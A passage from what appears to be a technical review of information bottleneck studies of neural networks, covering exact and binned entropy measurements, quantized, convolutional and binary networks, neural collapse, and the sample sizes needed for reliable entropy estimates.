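The exact measurements partly support each side of the 2018 dispute. They show no compression in ReLU layers, as Saxe and colleagues had reported, so that finding can't be dismissed as a poor estimate of the information. When Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the 2017 measurement with 30 bins on an unquantized tanh network, both phases appeared in every layer. In the exact measurement at 8 bits, compression appeared only in the last hidden layer and the output. Their conclusion that "the initial IB [information bottleneck] results were not artifacts of binning" is therefore too broad, because the exact measurement at this precision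 does not reproduce the compression that the 2017 plots showed in earlier layers.

An unquantized tanh network measured with 256 bins gave an information plane very similar to that of the 8-bit network, so binning this finely afterwards was a fair substitute for exact measurement in this case. For ReLU, the two methods also gave similar planes, but the exact values were slightly higher, and the binned version did not show the rise after epoch 1,800.

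All these curves are averages over runs, and averaging could hide a phase that occurs at different times in different runs. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore also plotted the variance between runs and, for each network, one run at a typical distance from the average. The average missed some minor rises and falls but represented the single run fairly well. The runs usually differed little where the information was high, as expected near its upper limit.

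### What changes at 4 bits and at 32 bits

Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the SZT experiment 30 times each with 4 and 32 bits per activation. At 32 bits, the information was higher throughout than at 4 bits and fell only very slowly from layer to layer. At 4 bits, several more layers of the tanh network had separate, visible curves. The 4-bit planes looked like the original binned ones for both tanh (2017) and ReLU (2018).

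A short calculation, which is not in the paper, helps to explain the resemblance for tanh. Suppose that a layer's activations run from −1 to 1. The top level of a quantized unit collects all activations within half a spacing of 1:

| Measurement or network | Top level or bin starts at | Weighted sum needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bins, after the fact | 0.933 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit network | 0.933 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit network | 0.996 | 3.1 |
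| 32-bit floating point | Just below 1 | 9 |

The end levels of the 4-bit network cover exactly the same ranges as the end bins of the 2017 measurement, and its other levels are twice as wide as the other bins. As the weights grow, activations therefore pile up in the network's end levels much as they did in the end bins, but the 4-bit network actually loses the distinctions between the inputs it merges. An 8-bit unit needs a weighted sum almost twice as large before it merges inputs in this way, and an ordinary 32-bit unit needs one about five times as large. Saxe and colleagues blamed saturation for an artificial compression, but it can also cause a real one when the network itself rounds.

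Each layer's capacity of kd bits also matters. At 4 bits, the three-unit layer has 4,096 patterns, as many as there are inputs. It could reach the ceiling only by giving every input its own pattern, which no ordinary training run would produce. The output layer has 16 patterns, so it can hold at most 4 bits. At 32 bits, the three-unit layer could in principle hold 96 bits, so capacity doesn't limit it in practice.

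The 4-bit networks fitted the data less well, and Lorenzen and colleagues infer from this that coarse binning leaves out information the network needs. The evidence for this is modest. In their supplement, they describe the loss of accuracy at 4 bits as slight, so most of what the coarse rounding removed was evidently not needed for the task. The 4-bit network was also trained with coarse activations and could adapt to them, unlike the network behind the 2017 plots. A small loss of accuracy after such adaptation suggests that some of the erased distinctions mattered, but it cannot show how much the original network relied on them.

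Precision therefore has a large effect on exact curves, as bin width does on binned ones. However, changing k produces different networks, each with its own accuracy and a correct curve, whereas changing the bins produces different curves for the same network, at most one of which can be right. Only the 32-bit curves describe an ordinary 32-bit network, and they are the flattest.

### Training on random labels first

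In the shuffled-label experiment described earlier, which Lorenzen and colleagues ran 20 times at 8 bits, I(T;Y) rose while the labels were shuffled, without any gain in accuracy. A fitting phase in a hidden layer, such as those in the ReLU layers of the main experiment, is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned anything about the classes, even when the measurement is exact.

Lorenzen and colleagues report no "lateral movement" in the output layer during the shuffled stage and link this to the unchanged accuracy. This remark is hard to interpret exactly, because accuracy relates more to the vertical axis, I(T;Y), than to the horizontal one. It is at least consistent with an output layer that began to classify correctly only after training switched to the true labels.

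### Five networks on MNIST

For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues first chose a task that would force a network to lose information. Their main network squeezes each 28-by-28 image through hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, so that two numbers must represent the digit. A ten-unit softmax layer then classifies it. They trained the network for 3,000 epochs. In the supplement, they compared it with four other networks in the same setup, including 8-bit activations, ReLU hidden layers and 20 runs each.

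The parameter counts (weights and biases) and capacities in the table below follow from the layer widths. The convolutional network's size depends on how it treats the edges of the image.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Capacity of the narrowest hidden layer, bits | Accuracy | Which curves move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-8-4-2 | 12,772 | 16 | Up to about 90% | Fitting in the last three hidden layers and the output; small compression phases in ReLU layers |
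| 16-12-8-4 | 12,954 | 32 | Close to or above 95% | Similar in shape to 16-8-4-2, at higher values |
| 16-8-4-2-4-8 | 12,884 | 16 | Better than 16-8-4-2, but short of 95% | Similar to 16-8-4-2; the last three hidden layers almost coincide |
| 10-10-10-10 | 8,290 | 80 | Close to or above 95% | Limited fitting and some compression in the output; nearly flat elsewhere |
| Two convolutional layers with pooling, then 20 units | 1,300 to 2,200 | 160 | Close to or above 95% | Some compression in the output; nearly flat elsewhere |

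In the 16-8-4-2 network, the two-unit layer has fewer possible patterns than there are images, so some collisions are unavoidable. The curves for the layers with 2, 4 and 8 units showed clear fitting, and the ReLU layers showed small compression phases at around epoch 1,500. The paper's summary that ReLU layers did not compress therefore applies to the SZT data but not to MNIST. Lorenzen and colleagues interpret the compression as a sign that representations of the same digit became more similar. A fall in I(X;T) by itself shows only that more images share a pattern. If I(T;Y) holds steady or rises at the same time, the images that share a pattern are mostly of the same digit.

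The narrow layer also explains the poor accuracy. The output layer receives only two numbers per image and can only divide their plane into ten regions with straight boundaries. Training accuracy declined at some stage, which the paper attributes to the training objective, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends on the probability given to the correct digit, so it can improve while the number of correct answers falls.

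In the **16-12-8-4** network, widening the narrowest layer from two units to four raised its capacity from 16 to 32 bits, well above the 16.1 bits needed to tell 70,000 images apart. The paper's main text counts wider bottlenecks among the networks whose measurements were constant and maximal. However, the supplement, which shows the plot, describes curves with the same shape as before but higher values. By this more specific description, the network was an intermediate case in which the curves still moved but had less room to do so.

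The hourglass network 16-8-4-2-4-8 adds two wider layers after the two-unit layer. These layers lost almost no information, so their curves lay on top of the two-unit layer's. Yet the network was more accurate than 16-8-4-2, which differs only in lacking them. The added layers probably helped by rearranging the two-number representation so that the output layer could separate the digits more easily. Such a one-to-one rearrangement cannot change a layer's position in the information plane.

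The **10-10-10-10** network has no especially narrow layer, and its hidden curves were almost flat. The output layer moved a little, with some compression but limited fitting, even though the network learned to classify about 95% of the digits. Fitting was likely limited because the measurement used all ten rounded probabilities, not just the winning digit. Even with untrained weights, most images can produce a unique set of rounded probabilities, so I(T;Y) can start near its maximum, as it does in a wide hidden layer.

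The same reasoning explains why other output layers show clear fitting. On the SZT data, the output layer has too few patterns to separate the inputs. In the 16-8-4-2 network, the output layer has plenty of patterns, but the layer before it has already merged many images. In both cases, some label information is missing at the start of training, so the measured amount can rise.

The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, each with 3-by-3 filters and two channels, and each followed by 2-by-2 max-pooling. A fully connected layer of 20 ReLU units comes next. The curves for its hidden layers were nearly flat, despite the pooling and the very small number of filters. The output layer showed some compression, and the paper mentions no fitting for it.

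Saxe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a larger ReLU network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. They estimated the information by adding noise instead of counting patterns, and found compression only in the final classification layer. A tanh network of the same size did compress.

The flat networks had no narrow layer, though they had the fewest parameters of the five. The convolutional one had at most about a sixth as many parameters as 16-8-4-2. All five are tiny by present standards, since a single layer in a current language model usually has thousands of units. If a layer of ten units is already wide enough to flatten the curves, there is little reason to expect an exact count over a data set of this size to show movement in such a model.

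The MNIST values are exact only for the images in the data set, and Lorenzen and colleagues state that they do not account for sampling uncertainty. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* objects that this sample is far too small, since a layer of eight 8-bit units has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns.

### An informative plot or a better network

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the information bottleneck, when computed exactly, is "a limited tool for analysing deep learning". They base this on a trade-off they found on MNIST. The network with a two-unit layer gave an informative plot but reached only around 90% accuracy. Networks with a wider bottleneck or none exceeded 95%, but according to the main text, only their last layer was distinguishable in the information plane.

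These networks do show the trade-off, but it is less strict than that summary suggests. According to the supplement, the 16-12-8-4 network was about as accurate as the networks with flat curves, but its curves kept their shape. There may be a range of widths in which a network performs well and still has enough collisions to produce a readable curve. The results do not show how wide that range is or whether it exists for harder tasks, because they cover only two networks at each end and one in between.

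An MNIST convolutional network can change measurably during training even when its exact curves are flat. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) added a little noise to the layers of such a network and found several fitting and compression phases during training. With noise, the distance between two representations affects the result. According to Butakov and colleagues, researchers had previously been able to test the two-phase hypothesis only on special classes of networks, including quantized ones.

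Lorenzen and colleagues say their study's biggest limitation is that it did not settle the dispute about compression, because the answer depended on the network. They see its main contribution as removing measurement error, so that researchers can debate whether the information bottleneck is useful rather than how to estimate it. They achieved this for the SZT data. For wide networks, they could also compute exact values, but these were nearly the same at every epoch.

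Coarser rounding might not make such networks more informative. A layer of ten units has a capacity of 40 bits at 4 bits per unit and 20 bits at 2 bits per unit, both above the MNIST ceiling of 16.1 bits. The capacity drops below the ceiling only at 1 bit per unit, where the layer can hold 10 bits, or 1,024 patterns for 70,000 images.

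## An MNIST convolutional network measured with two bins per unit

Goldfeld and colleagues had already measured a convolutional network with much wider layers at 1 bit per unit in 2019. For 10,000 MNIST images, they recorded only whether each unit's activation was above zero, and computed the entropy of the resulting patterns. They rounded the activations only for the measurement, so the network itself kept its full precision. The entropy of the hidden layers still stayed at about 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, throughout training. Meanwhile, the entropy of single units fell, and images of the same digit ended up closer together than images of different digits.

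### Which layers stayed at the ceiling

The network has four layers. The first three apply batch normalization and tanh, and the first two then apply 2-by-2 max-pooling. The sizes below follow from the architecture.

| Layer | Type | Values per image | Most that two bins per unit can hold, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional, 16 filters of 5 by 5 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| 2 | Convolutional, 32 filters of 5 by 5 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
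| 3 | Fully connected | 128 | 128 |
| 4 | Fully connected, output scores | 10 | 10 |

Goldfeld and colleagues trained the network for 128 epochs with dropout, on randomly shifted, rotated and sheared copies of the training images. Over eight runs, it misclassified an average of 39 validation images, an accuracy of 99.6%. They switched dropout off for the measurement, so the same image always produced the same activations.

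The paper reports entropy near the maximum for "all layers", but this must mean the first three layers, without the output layer. The output layer has ten units with two bins each, which allow only 1,024 patterns, so its entropy is at most 10 bits. The two bins also cover only the range of tanh, from −1 to 1, and the output scores can fall outside it.

Even two bins per unit were too fine, and the earlier collision estimate, a loss of at most about Nq bits, shows why. If each unit were positive for a random half of the images, independently of the others, 20 units would be enough to keep the loss to 0.01 bits, and the third layer has 128. Batch normalization also helps keep the loss small there. It centres each unit's activations near zero, apart from a learned offset, which makes a unit less likely to have the same sign for every image.

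Max-pooling works in the other direction. A pooled value is positive if any of the four activations in its block is positive, which happens 15 times out of 16 if the four signs are independent and evenly split. A sign with those odds carries only 0.34 bits, and it would take about 110 of them, instead of 20, to keep the loss equally small. The convolutional layers have at least 1,568. Many of these values are correlated, and those near the blank edges of the image hardly vary, but there are still more than enough to keep the loss small.

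Because the ceiling depends on the sample size, the measurement would stay flat even if the third layer's entropy over all possible digits changed a lot, such as by falling from 60 to 40 bits. The plateau does show that nearly every one of these 10,000 images still has its own pattern after pooling and reduction to signs.

### What changed in single units and in distances

Goldfeld and colleagues also computed the entropy of each unit in the third layer separately, with bin widths from 0.0001 to 0.1. They fitted a straight line to each unit's entropy over epochs 1 to 128 and averaged the slopes. Even at the bin width where the decline was smallest, the average unit lost about 0.003 bits per epoch, or 0.4 bits over the whole period. The entropy of a tanh unit can be at most 4.3 bits when the bins are 0.1 wide. The standard deviation of the slopes across units was at most half that smallest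 average decline. If these rounded figures are exact, at least four-fifths of the units lost entropy, whatever the distribution of the slopes.

Saturation alone can lower a unit's entropy, so a fall in entropy does not by itself show that the layer groups images by digit. The fitted lines start at epoch 1, so they omit any change during the first pass through the data.

Goldfeld and colleagues plotted the distances between pairs of validation images, with same-digit pairs separate from different-digit pairs, for the raw pixels and all four layers, before training and after epochs 1, 32 and 128. In the raw pixels, same-digit pairs tend to be closer, but the two distributions overlap substantially. The convolutional layers barely reduce the overlap. Each value in the second layer depends on a patch of at most 16 by 16 pixels of the 28 by 28 image, and the features learned there appear to be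 fairly generic. The two fully connected layers, which receive the whole image, separate the distributions after one epoch.

This early separation is not very consistent with a compression phase that begins only after fitting. Much of the class structure was in place after one epoch, while the entropy of single units declined gradually over the next 127 epochs.

### How classes can cluster while entropy stays flat

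There are roughly 1,000 images of each digit, so the ceiling of 13.3 bits consists of about 3.3 bits for identifying the digit, I(T;Y), and about 10 bits for telling apart the images of that digit, H(T|Y). Clustering lowers H(T|Y) only when images of the same digit collide.

A toy layer, not taken from the paper, shows how much clustering can happen first. It has 128 units that each output −1 or 1. Some units have a randomly chosen sign that is fixed for each digit, and the rest take a random sign for each image. The distances in the table are root-mean-square values.

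| Units that vary within a digit | Distance, same digit | Distance, different digits | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 16 | 13.29 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 16 | 13.29 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 16 | 13.26 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 16 | 12.48 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16 | 8.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 3.32 |

With 20 varying units, images of the same digit are already 2.5 times closer together than images of different digits, yet the entropy has fallen by less than 0.001 bits. The entropy drops visibly only when about ten varying units are left.

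Falling entropy in single units has little effect for a similar reason. The layer's entropy can't exceed the sum of its units' entropies, but that sum is far above the ceiling. If the two-bin entropy of each of the 128 units fell from 1 bit to 0.6 bits, the sum would still be about 77 bits.

Real activations are continuous, so the position of the bin boundary also matters. If a unit's boundary is at zero, two images of the same digit with activations of −0.01 and 0.01 fall into different bins, even though the activations are almost identical. Each of the 128 units has a boundary that may split a cluster this way, and one split is enough to give two images different patterns.

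Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned entropy does not track compression in this network because the layers have so many units. This limits their broader claim that binned entropy measures clustering. It can do so in narrow layers, such as those of the SZT network, but in the convolutional network the evidence for clustering came from single units and distances.

### The same plateau in other networks

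Geiger collects other cases in which the measured I(X;T) reached its ceiling, including the larger ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST. The values for its hidden layers ended at the ceiling both with bins 0.5 wide and with an estimator that assumes added noise of variance 0.1. Unlike the convolutional network's curves, these rose to the ceiling during training. This is consistent with activations growing and moving the images further apart relative to the bins or the noise.

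Abrol and Tanner found the plateau in a much deeper, 200-layer network, also trained on MNIST. According to Geiger, information about the input quickly rose to log₂ N bits and information about the label to 3.3 bits in all layers but the last, with both tanh and ReLU, and no compression followed. This estimate, too, assumed added noise, which blurs small differences, so the images must have stayed clearly apart in nearly 200 successive layers. That is stronger evidence than differences in a late decimal place would be.

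One of the reviewed studies, by Noshad and colleagues, reported compression in a convolutional ReLU network. They sorted activations into bins and then used a random hash function to assign each bin a code, and different bins sometimes shared a code. Geiger considers clustering a possible explanation for the compression, since nearby activations receive the same code. But the study found no significant fitting phase, because the label information was high from the start or after very few epochs.

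Geiger concludes from the plateaus that convolutional layers seem to act as invertible functions throughout training, at least on the data set. This means that the activations identify each image in the set, but it doesn't imply that anyone could reconstruct a new image from its activations.

Since these networks classify well, Geiger argues that generalization does not require a low I(X;T), and that a good representation need not be a minimal sufficient statistic. Networks that are invertible by design support the same conclusion. The argument is convincing for I(X;T) as measured on a data set, because a single accurate network with I(X;T) at its maximum is enough to show that a low value isn't necessary. It leaves open whether accurate networks must discard detail in some other sense, such as by losing information about the distances between images.

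Geiger is more cautious about interpreting a falling curve than Goldfeld and colleagues, who call clustering the phenomenon of interest. Geiger thinks a falling curve is usually consistent with some geometric change, which could be clustering or an overall shrinking of the activations. A network can also classify well without either. Geiger's example is a network with added noise in the 2019 paper, where the classes did not form tight clusters.

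### Neural collapse as an explanation

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) proved a theorem linking clustering to compression. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in a classifier's training, the training examples of each class converge towards a single point in the last hidden layer, and the points for the different classes spread out evenly.

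The theorem uses a measure of how loose the clusters are. Divide all representations by the length of the longest one, and let V be the average squared distance between a representation and the average for its class. Then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. For the noisy representation T,

I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

The left side is the information about the input that doesn't help predict the label. The bound holds because noise makes an image harder to distinguish from its class average, especially when the two are close.

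The bound is useful only for very tight clusters. With σ = 0.01 and V = 0.01, it allows 72 bits of irrelevant information. It falls below 1 bit only when V is less than 0.00014, where a typical image's distance from its class average is less than about 1.2% of the maximum length, similar to σ. As σ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit unless the clusters have collapsed completely, so it allows the exact, noise-free curve to stay at its ceiling while the classes cluster.

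Sakamoto and Sato also offer a possible explanation for late compression. For networks trained by gradient descent on squared error with weight decay of strength λ, they prove, under further assumptions about the architecture and starting weights, that the training error becomes small after a number of steps that does not depend on λ. V on the training set becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/λ, so the guaranteed time for clustering is longer when weight decay is weaker. These times are upper bounds, and clustering may finish earlier. They also prove that the difference between V on training examples and on new ones shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class.

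Their main experiments used a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST with three hidden layers of 200 units. Stronger weight decay made the clusters tighten earlier, and the estimated irrelevant information also fell earlier, though with a slight lag at the larger weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3. The estimates are rough. They required first reducing each variable to four dimensions, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A second measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

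Sakamoto and Sato also made the starting weights eight times larger than normal, following earlier work on grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. In the run they show, test accuracy was only 88% after 100,000 steps. Goldfeld and colleagues' convolutional network reached 99.6% and separated its classes after one epoch, so a theory of delayed clustering may describe only part of what happens in ordinary training.

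The two-bin measurement also rules out complete collapse in the third layer. If every validation image had reached its class average there, the layer would have had ten sign patterns and an entropy of 3.3 bits. Its entropy stayed near 13.3 bits, so images of the same digit still varied. Where the class averages lie close to zero, however, very small differences between images could be enough to produce this entropy.

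*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* examines about 500 trained models with built-in noise, covering eight architectures and five image and text data sets. Models with less information about the input tended to have looser clusters, whereas tighter clusters would be expected if clustering were the main cause of compression. On the training data, the rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 for models that learned how much noise to add, and −0.46 for models with continuously varying dropout. The correlation also depended on the set-up, with values of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three individual dropout experiments.

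One reason is that a model can lose information by tightening its clusters or by adding noise, and adding noise does not tighten the clusters. Sakamoto and Sato's theorem still holds, because it fixes the noise relative to the size of the activations and shows only that tight clusters imply little irrelevant information. The converse does not follow, so a low I(X;T) in a noisy network is weak evidence of clustering. Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, the 500 models were also measured at the end of training, so the results show how finished models compare but not whether information and distances fall together while a single network trains.

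## Binary networks small enough for their entropy to be estimated

The convolutional network's plateau of 13.3 bits would have been higher with more images. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger criticize much of the earlier work, including the measurements on 8-bit networks, for this dependence on sample size. If a layer has far more possible patterns than the data set's N inputs, its measured entropy can stay at log₂ N even while its true entropy changes. They therefore trained 375 networks with binary units and measured only narrow layers, mostly of ten units. Most of these layers compressed, but compression was associated with higher accuracy in some architectures and lower accuracy in others.

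### How a small sample saturates

One can estimate a layer's entropy by counting how often each pattern occurs among N inputs and using these frequencies in the entropy formula in place of the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits. It is also too low on average, because patterns missing from the sample add nothing to it.

Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem on artificial data with a known entropy. They drew 1,000 samples of D independent binary variables, for every D from 1 to 20, and repeated this 20 times. Each variable was 1 with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The true entropy grows linearly with D, but the estimates began to fall below it at about seven variables and then levelled off towards log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

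The table gives the average estimate that theory predicts for this test. The figures are original calculations, not readings from their plot.

| Variables | Possible patterns | True entropy at 0.5, bits | Estimate | True entropy at 0.9, bits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 7.00 | 6.91 | 3.28 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.00 | 9.15 | 4.69 | 4.50 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15.00 | 9.94 | 7.03 | 6.34 |
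| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 9.96 | 9.38 | 7.74 |

When the probability is 0.5, all patterns are equally likely, and beyond ten variables the estimate mostly reflects the sample size. When it is 0.9, a few patterns are common and most are very rare, so the same number of possible patterns distorts the estimate less. But an estimate can be well below the ceiling and still be wrong, as in the last row, where it is off by 1.6 bits.

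### How many samples are enough

Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary units and 10,000 samples for ten. They base these limits on Wu and Yang (2014), *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. For a variable with k possible values and N samples, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate combines a bias of order k/N with a random scatter of order log k/√N. The bias shrinks faster as N grows, and the two are equal when N is about k²/(log k)². Better estimators exist for smaller N, but above that number none can beat the plug-in estimate by more than a constant factor.

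This boundary tells a researcher when to look for a better estimator, which is a different matter from when the estimate is accurate. Wu and Yang also proved that the plug-in error becomes small once N is large compared with k, without the square. When most patterns occur several times, the average shortfall is close to

(k − 1)/(2N) nats,

where one nat is 1.44 bits and k counts only the patterns that have a non-zero probability. The table compares the two criteria, assuming that every pattern can occur.

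| Binary units | Possible patterns k | Samples for a shortfall of 0.1 bits | k²/(log₂ k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 920 | 330 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,400 | 10,500 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 470,000 | 17 million |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10³⁴ |

For layers of seven to ten units, the criteria roughly agree, so the limits are sensible in practice. They are still approximate, because Wu and Yang's theorem does not specify the constant factor, and using natural logarithms, as Wu and Yang do, raises the boundary for ten units from about 10,500 samples to 21,800.

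For wider layers, the squared criterion gives a much larger sample size than necessary. Nothnagel and Geiger present their limits as sufficient conditions, but they treat them as requirements when they criticize the 8-bit study. They write that a layer of eight 8-bit units, which has as many patterns as 64 binary units (about 10¹⁹), would need about 10³⁵ samples. About 10²⁰ would be enough even if the layer used all its patterns equally. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so this lower figure still doesn't make the measurement reliable.

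Few trained layers use all their patterns equally, and a low true entropy makes estimation easier. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015) showed in *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* that the plug-in estimate needs noticeably fewer samples when the entropy is far below its maximum, but that this gain vanishes quickly as the number of possible patterns grows beyond the sample size. Rare patterns cause the error. Suppose a layer gives one pattern for 90% of inputs and spreads the other 10% evenly over a million patterns. Its true entropy is about 2.5 bits, but 60,000 inputs would give an estimate of about 1.7. Nothnagel and Geiger are therefore right that assuming a small true entropy is not enough to justify trusting the estimate.

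One can still bound the error without knowing the distribution. The average shortfall equals the average relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities, and a standard inequality limits this to

log₂(1 + (k − 1)/N) bits.

The bound is 0.14 bits for ten binary units and 10,000 images. With twelve units it rises to 0.5 bits, which would be tolerable for a curve that falls by several bits. With eight 8-bit units and 70,000 images it is 48 bits, which is useless.

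Estimates of I(T;Y), the vertical axis of the information plane, are less reliable than these limits suggest. Each estimate is the total entropy minus the average entropy within a class, and each of the ten classes has only a tenth of the images. If ten binary units produce all 1,024 patterns equally often, regardless of the label, the true I(T;Y) is zero. But with 10,000 images, the estimated total entropy is about 9.92 bits, while the estimate within a class of 1,000 images is only 9.15, as in the earlier table, so the estimated I(T;Y) would be 0.77 bits. This error should be much smaller once training has reduced the number of patterns in use, so it can hide part of a rise in I(T;Y) early in training.

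### A whole population and a sample

None of this affects the SZT data if one counts all 4,096 possible inputs, as Lorenzen and colleagues did, because the plug-in formula then gives the exact entropy for a layer of any width.

Nothnagel and Geiger instead measured the SZT networks on a validation set of about 820 inputs, which lowers the ceiling from 12 bits to 9.7 and introduces avoidable sampling error. They mark their own layers of eight and ten units as too wide for reliable estimates. Counting over all 4,096 inputs would have removed that problem.

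The objection does apply to MNIST, where the images are only a sample, but it matters less for narrow layers. The two-unit layer in the main MNIST network of Lorenzen and colleagues has 65,536 patterns, so by the bound its average shortfall is below one bit. The curve for that layer is therefore a fair guide to the population, even though the squared criterion requires a sample about 240 times larger.

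A curve exactly at the ceiling still rules out strong compression, such as a collapse to ten patterns. If 10,000 random images produce no repeated pattern, one can infer with 99% confidence that the layer's entropy over all images is at least 21 bits (again an original calculation). This bound can exceed log₂ N because it uses the number of repeats. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a lower bound much above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. For 10,000 samples this limit is about 34 bits, far more than log₂ N.

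### Twenty units at 3.3 bits

The entropy estimate for a layer does not have to saturate when the layer has more possible patterns than there are images. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, needed the entropy of a hidden layer to identify which units pass on information about which digit. Their network had a single hidden layer of 20 tanh units and reached 96% accuracy on MNIST. After training, they sorted each unit's activations into two clusters and replaced them with 0 or 1, which gives 2²⁰ possible patterns, about a million, for 60,000 images. They measured an entropy of 3.319 bits, whereas a saturated estimate would have been close to 15.9 bits.

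They took this as proof that the sample was large enough, since 3.319 bits correspond to about ten equally common patterns. The reasoning is circular because it uses the estimate to check itself. The bound above is a better check, since it limits the average shortfall to 4.2 bits for a million patterns and 60,000 images. A measured value of 3.3 bits therefore implies a true value of at most about 7.5 bits, give or take a little random scatter, which is less than half the ceiling.

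Hintze and Adami also argue that a trained network's hidden entropy should always end up close to its output entropy. The convolutional network of Goldfeld and colleagues is a counterexample, since it classified better and the entropy of its 128-unit layer stayed at the ceiling with two bins per unit.

The figure of 3.319 bits is surprisingly low. It is within 0.003 bits of log₂ 10, so nearly all images of the same digit would have to produce the same 20 values. If each unit took its less common value for only 1% of the images of a digit, independently of the other units, the entropy would be about 4.9 bits. A single layer that reads raw pixels is unlikely to be that uniform in a network that gets 4% of the digits wrong. Hintze and Adami report that the unrounded activations form about ten clusters, but loose clusters would also fit that description. The result needs repeating before anyone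 relies on the exact number. If it is right, the number of possible patterns alone does not determine whether an estimate saturates.

### The first study of binary networks

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) drew the first information planes for networks whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. For the SZT data, they used hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. I(X;T) started low and showed no separate compression phase, while I(T;Y) rose. They concluded that binary networks fit their labels and form compact representations at the same time, because they lack the capacity to store details of individual inputs.

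The starting value is low in large part because these layers are narrow. None of them could reach the 12-bit ceiling, and the last could hold only 2 bits.

They also did not find the shift to noise-dominated gradient updates that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 explanation of compression requires. The mean and the spread of the gradients stayed on a similar scale throughout training.

On MNIST, a binary network with a first layer of 1,024 units and later layers of 20 showed strong compression from the start of training. Nothnagel and Geiger object that even 20 units have about a million possible patterns, too many to estimate the entropy from 60,000 images. That makes the starting values unreliable, but not the direction of change. The plug-in estimate falls only when more images share patterns or when the shared patterns become more common. If the curve starts near the estimate's ceiling,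 the true fall may well be larger than the plotted one, because saturation hides part of it.

Raj and colleagues also compared one ordinary network with one binary network on MNIST with shuffled labels. The ordinary network memorized many of the labels, and its I(X;T) increased after the first few epochs. The binary network's accuracy did not rise, and both information values in its hidden layers rose briefly and then fell back. Raj and colleagues take this as a sign that binary networks learn only meaningful relationships. But they tested only one network of each kind, so this particular binary network may equally have been hard to train.

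### The 375 networks

Nothnagel and Geiger only partly binarized their networks. They kept the weights at full precision and gave binary activations only to the fully connected hidden layers, so any convolutional layers before them worked with ordinary numbers. They trained the networks on the SZT data, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They ran each of 125 set-ups three times, for 3,000 epochs per run.

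Most of the image networks had wide early layers and a last hidden layer of ten units, small enough to measure with the 10,000 test images. One architecture was the MNIST network of Raj and colleagues with such a layer added at the end. Others had a narrow layer of 2 to 10 units shortly before the ten-unit layer, or had the binary layers after the convolutional part of LeNet5, a small, well-known image network. In many set-ups, weight decay also varied over ten strengths from 0.1 to 2.

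They summarized each layer's curve with a compression factor,

ρ = (highest I(X;T) − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T).

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a factor of 25%. The large majority of experiments reached at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression, clearly on the SZT data and CIFAR-10 and less clearly on the other two data sets.

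These numbers show that information about the input often ends below its peak, but not that there is a compression phase in the original sense, a late fall that follows fitting. The factor is positive whenever the last epochs are below the maximum, even if the curve is rising again. In the three runs that Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, the maximum came at the first epoch. Their explanation is that small random starting weights already produce a variety of binary patterns, whereas in an ordinary tanh network they produce activations near zero, which fill only a few bins.

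The three runs also differ a good deal from one another:

- On MNIST, the network modelled on Raj and colleagues compressed strongly within the first hundred epochs and ended slightly above 3.3 bits, so most images of a digit probably shared a pattern. Its accuracy was 96.8%. This confirms the earlier finding of strong compression, in a layer narrow enough to measure.
- On FashionMNIST, a small network's last hidden layer lost information and then regained it, ending near the level of the layer before it. Accuracy was 83.0%.
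- On CIFAR-10, a LeNet5 network lost input information early, faster than it gained label information, and reached only 53.3%. Here compression came before most of the fitting, the reverse of the order in the 2017 plots.

### Compression and accuracy

To test whether compression helps, Nothnagel and Geiger averaged each model's I(X;T) and validation accuracy over the last 50 epochs, then computed the rank correlation between the two averages within each group of models. A rank correlation is 1 when both quantities put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Because I(X;T) measures the information that remains in the layer, a negative correlation means that more compressed models tended to be more accurate.

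The table below shows the results for the last hidden layer of the image networks. The first column lists the widths of the binary layers, where A is a width between 2 and 10.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| LeNet5, then 120-84-10 | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
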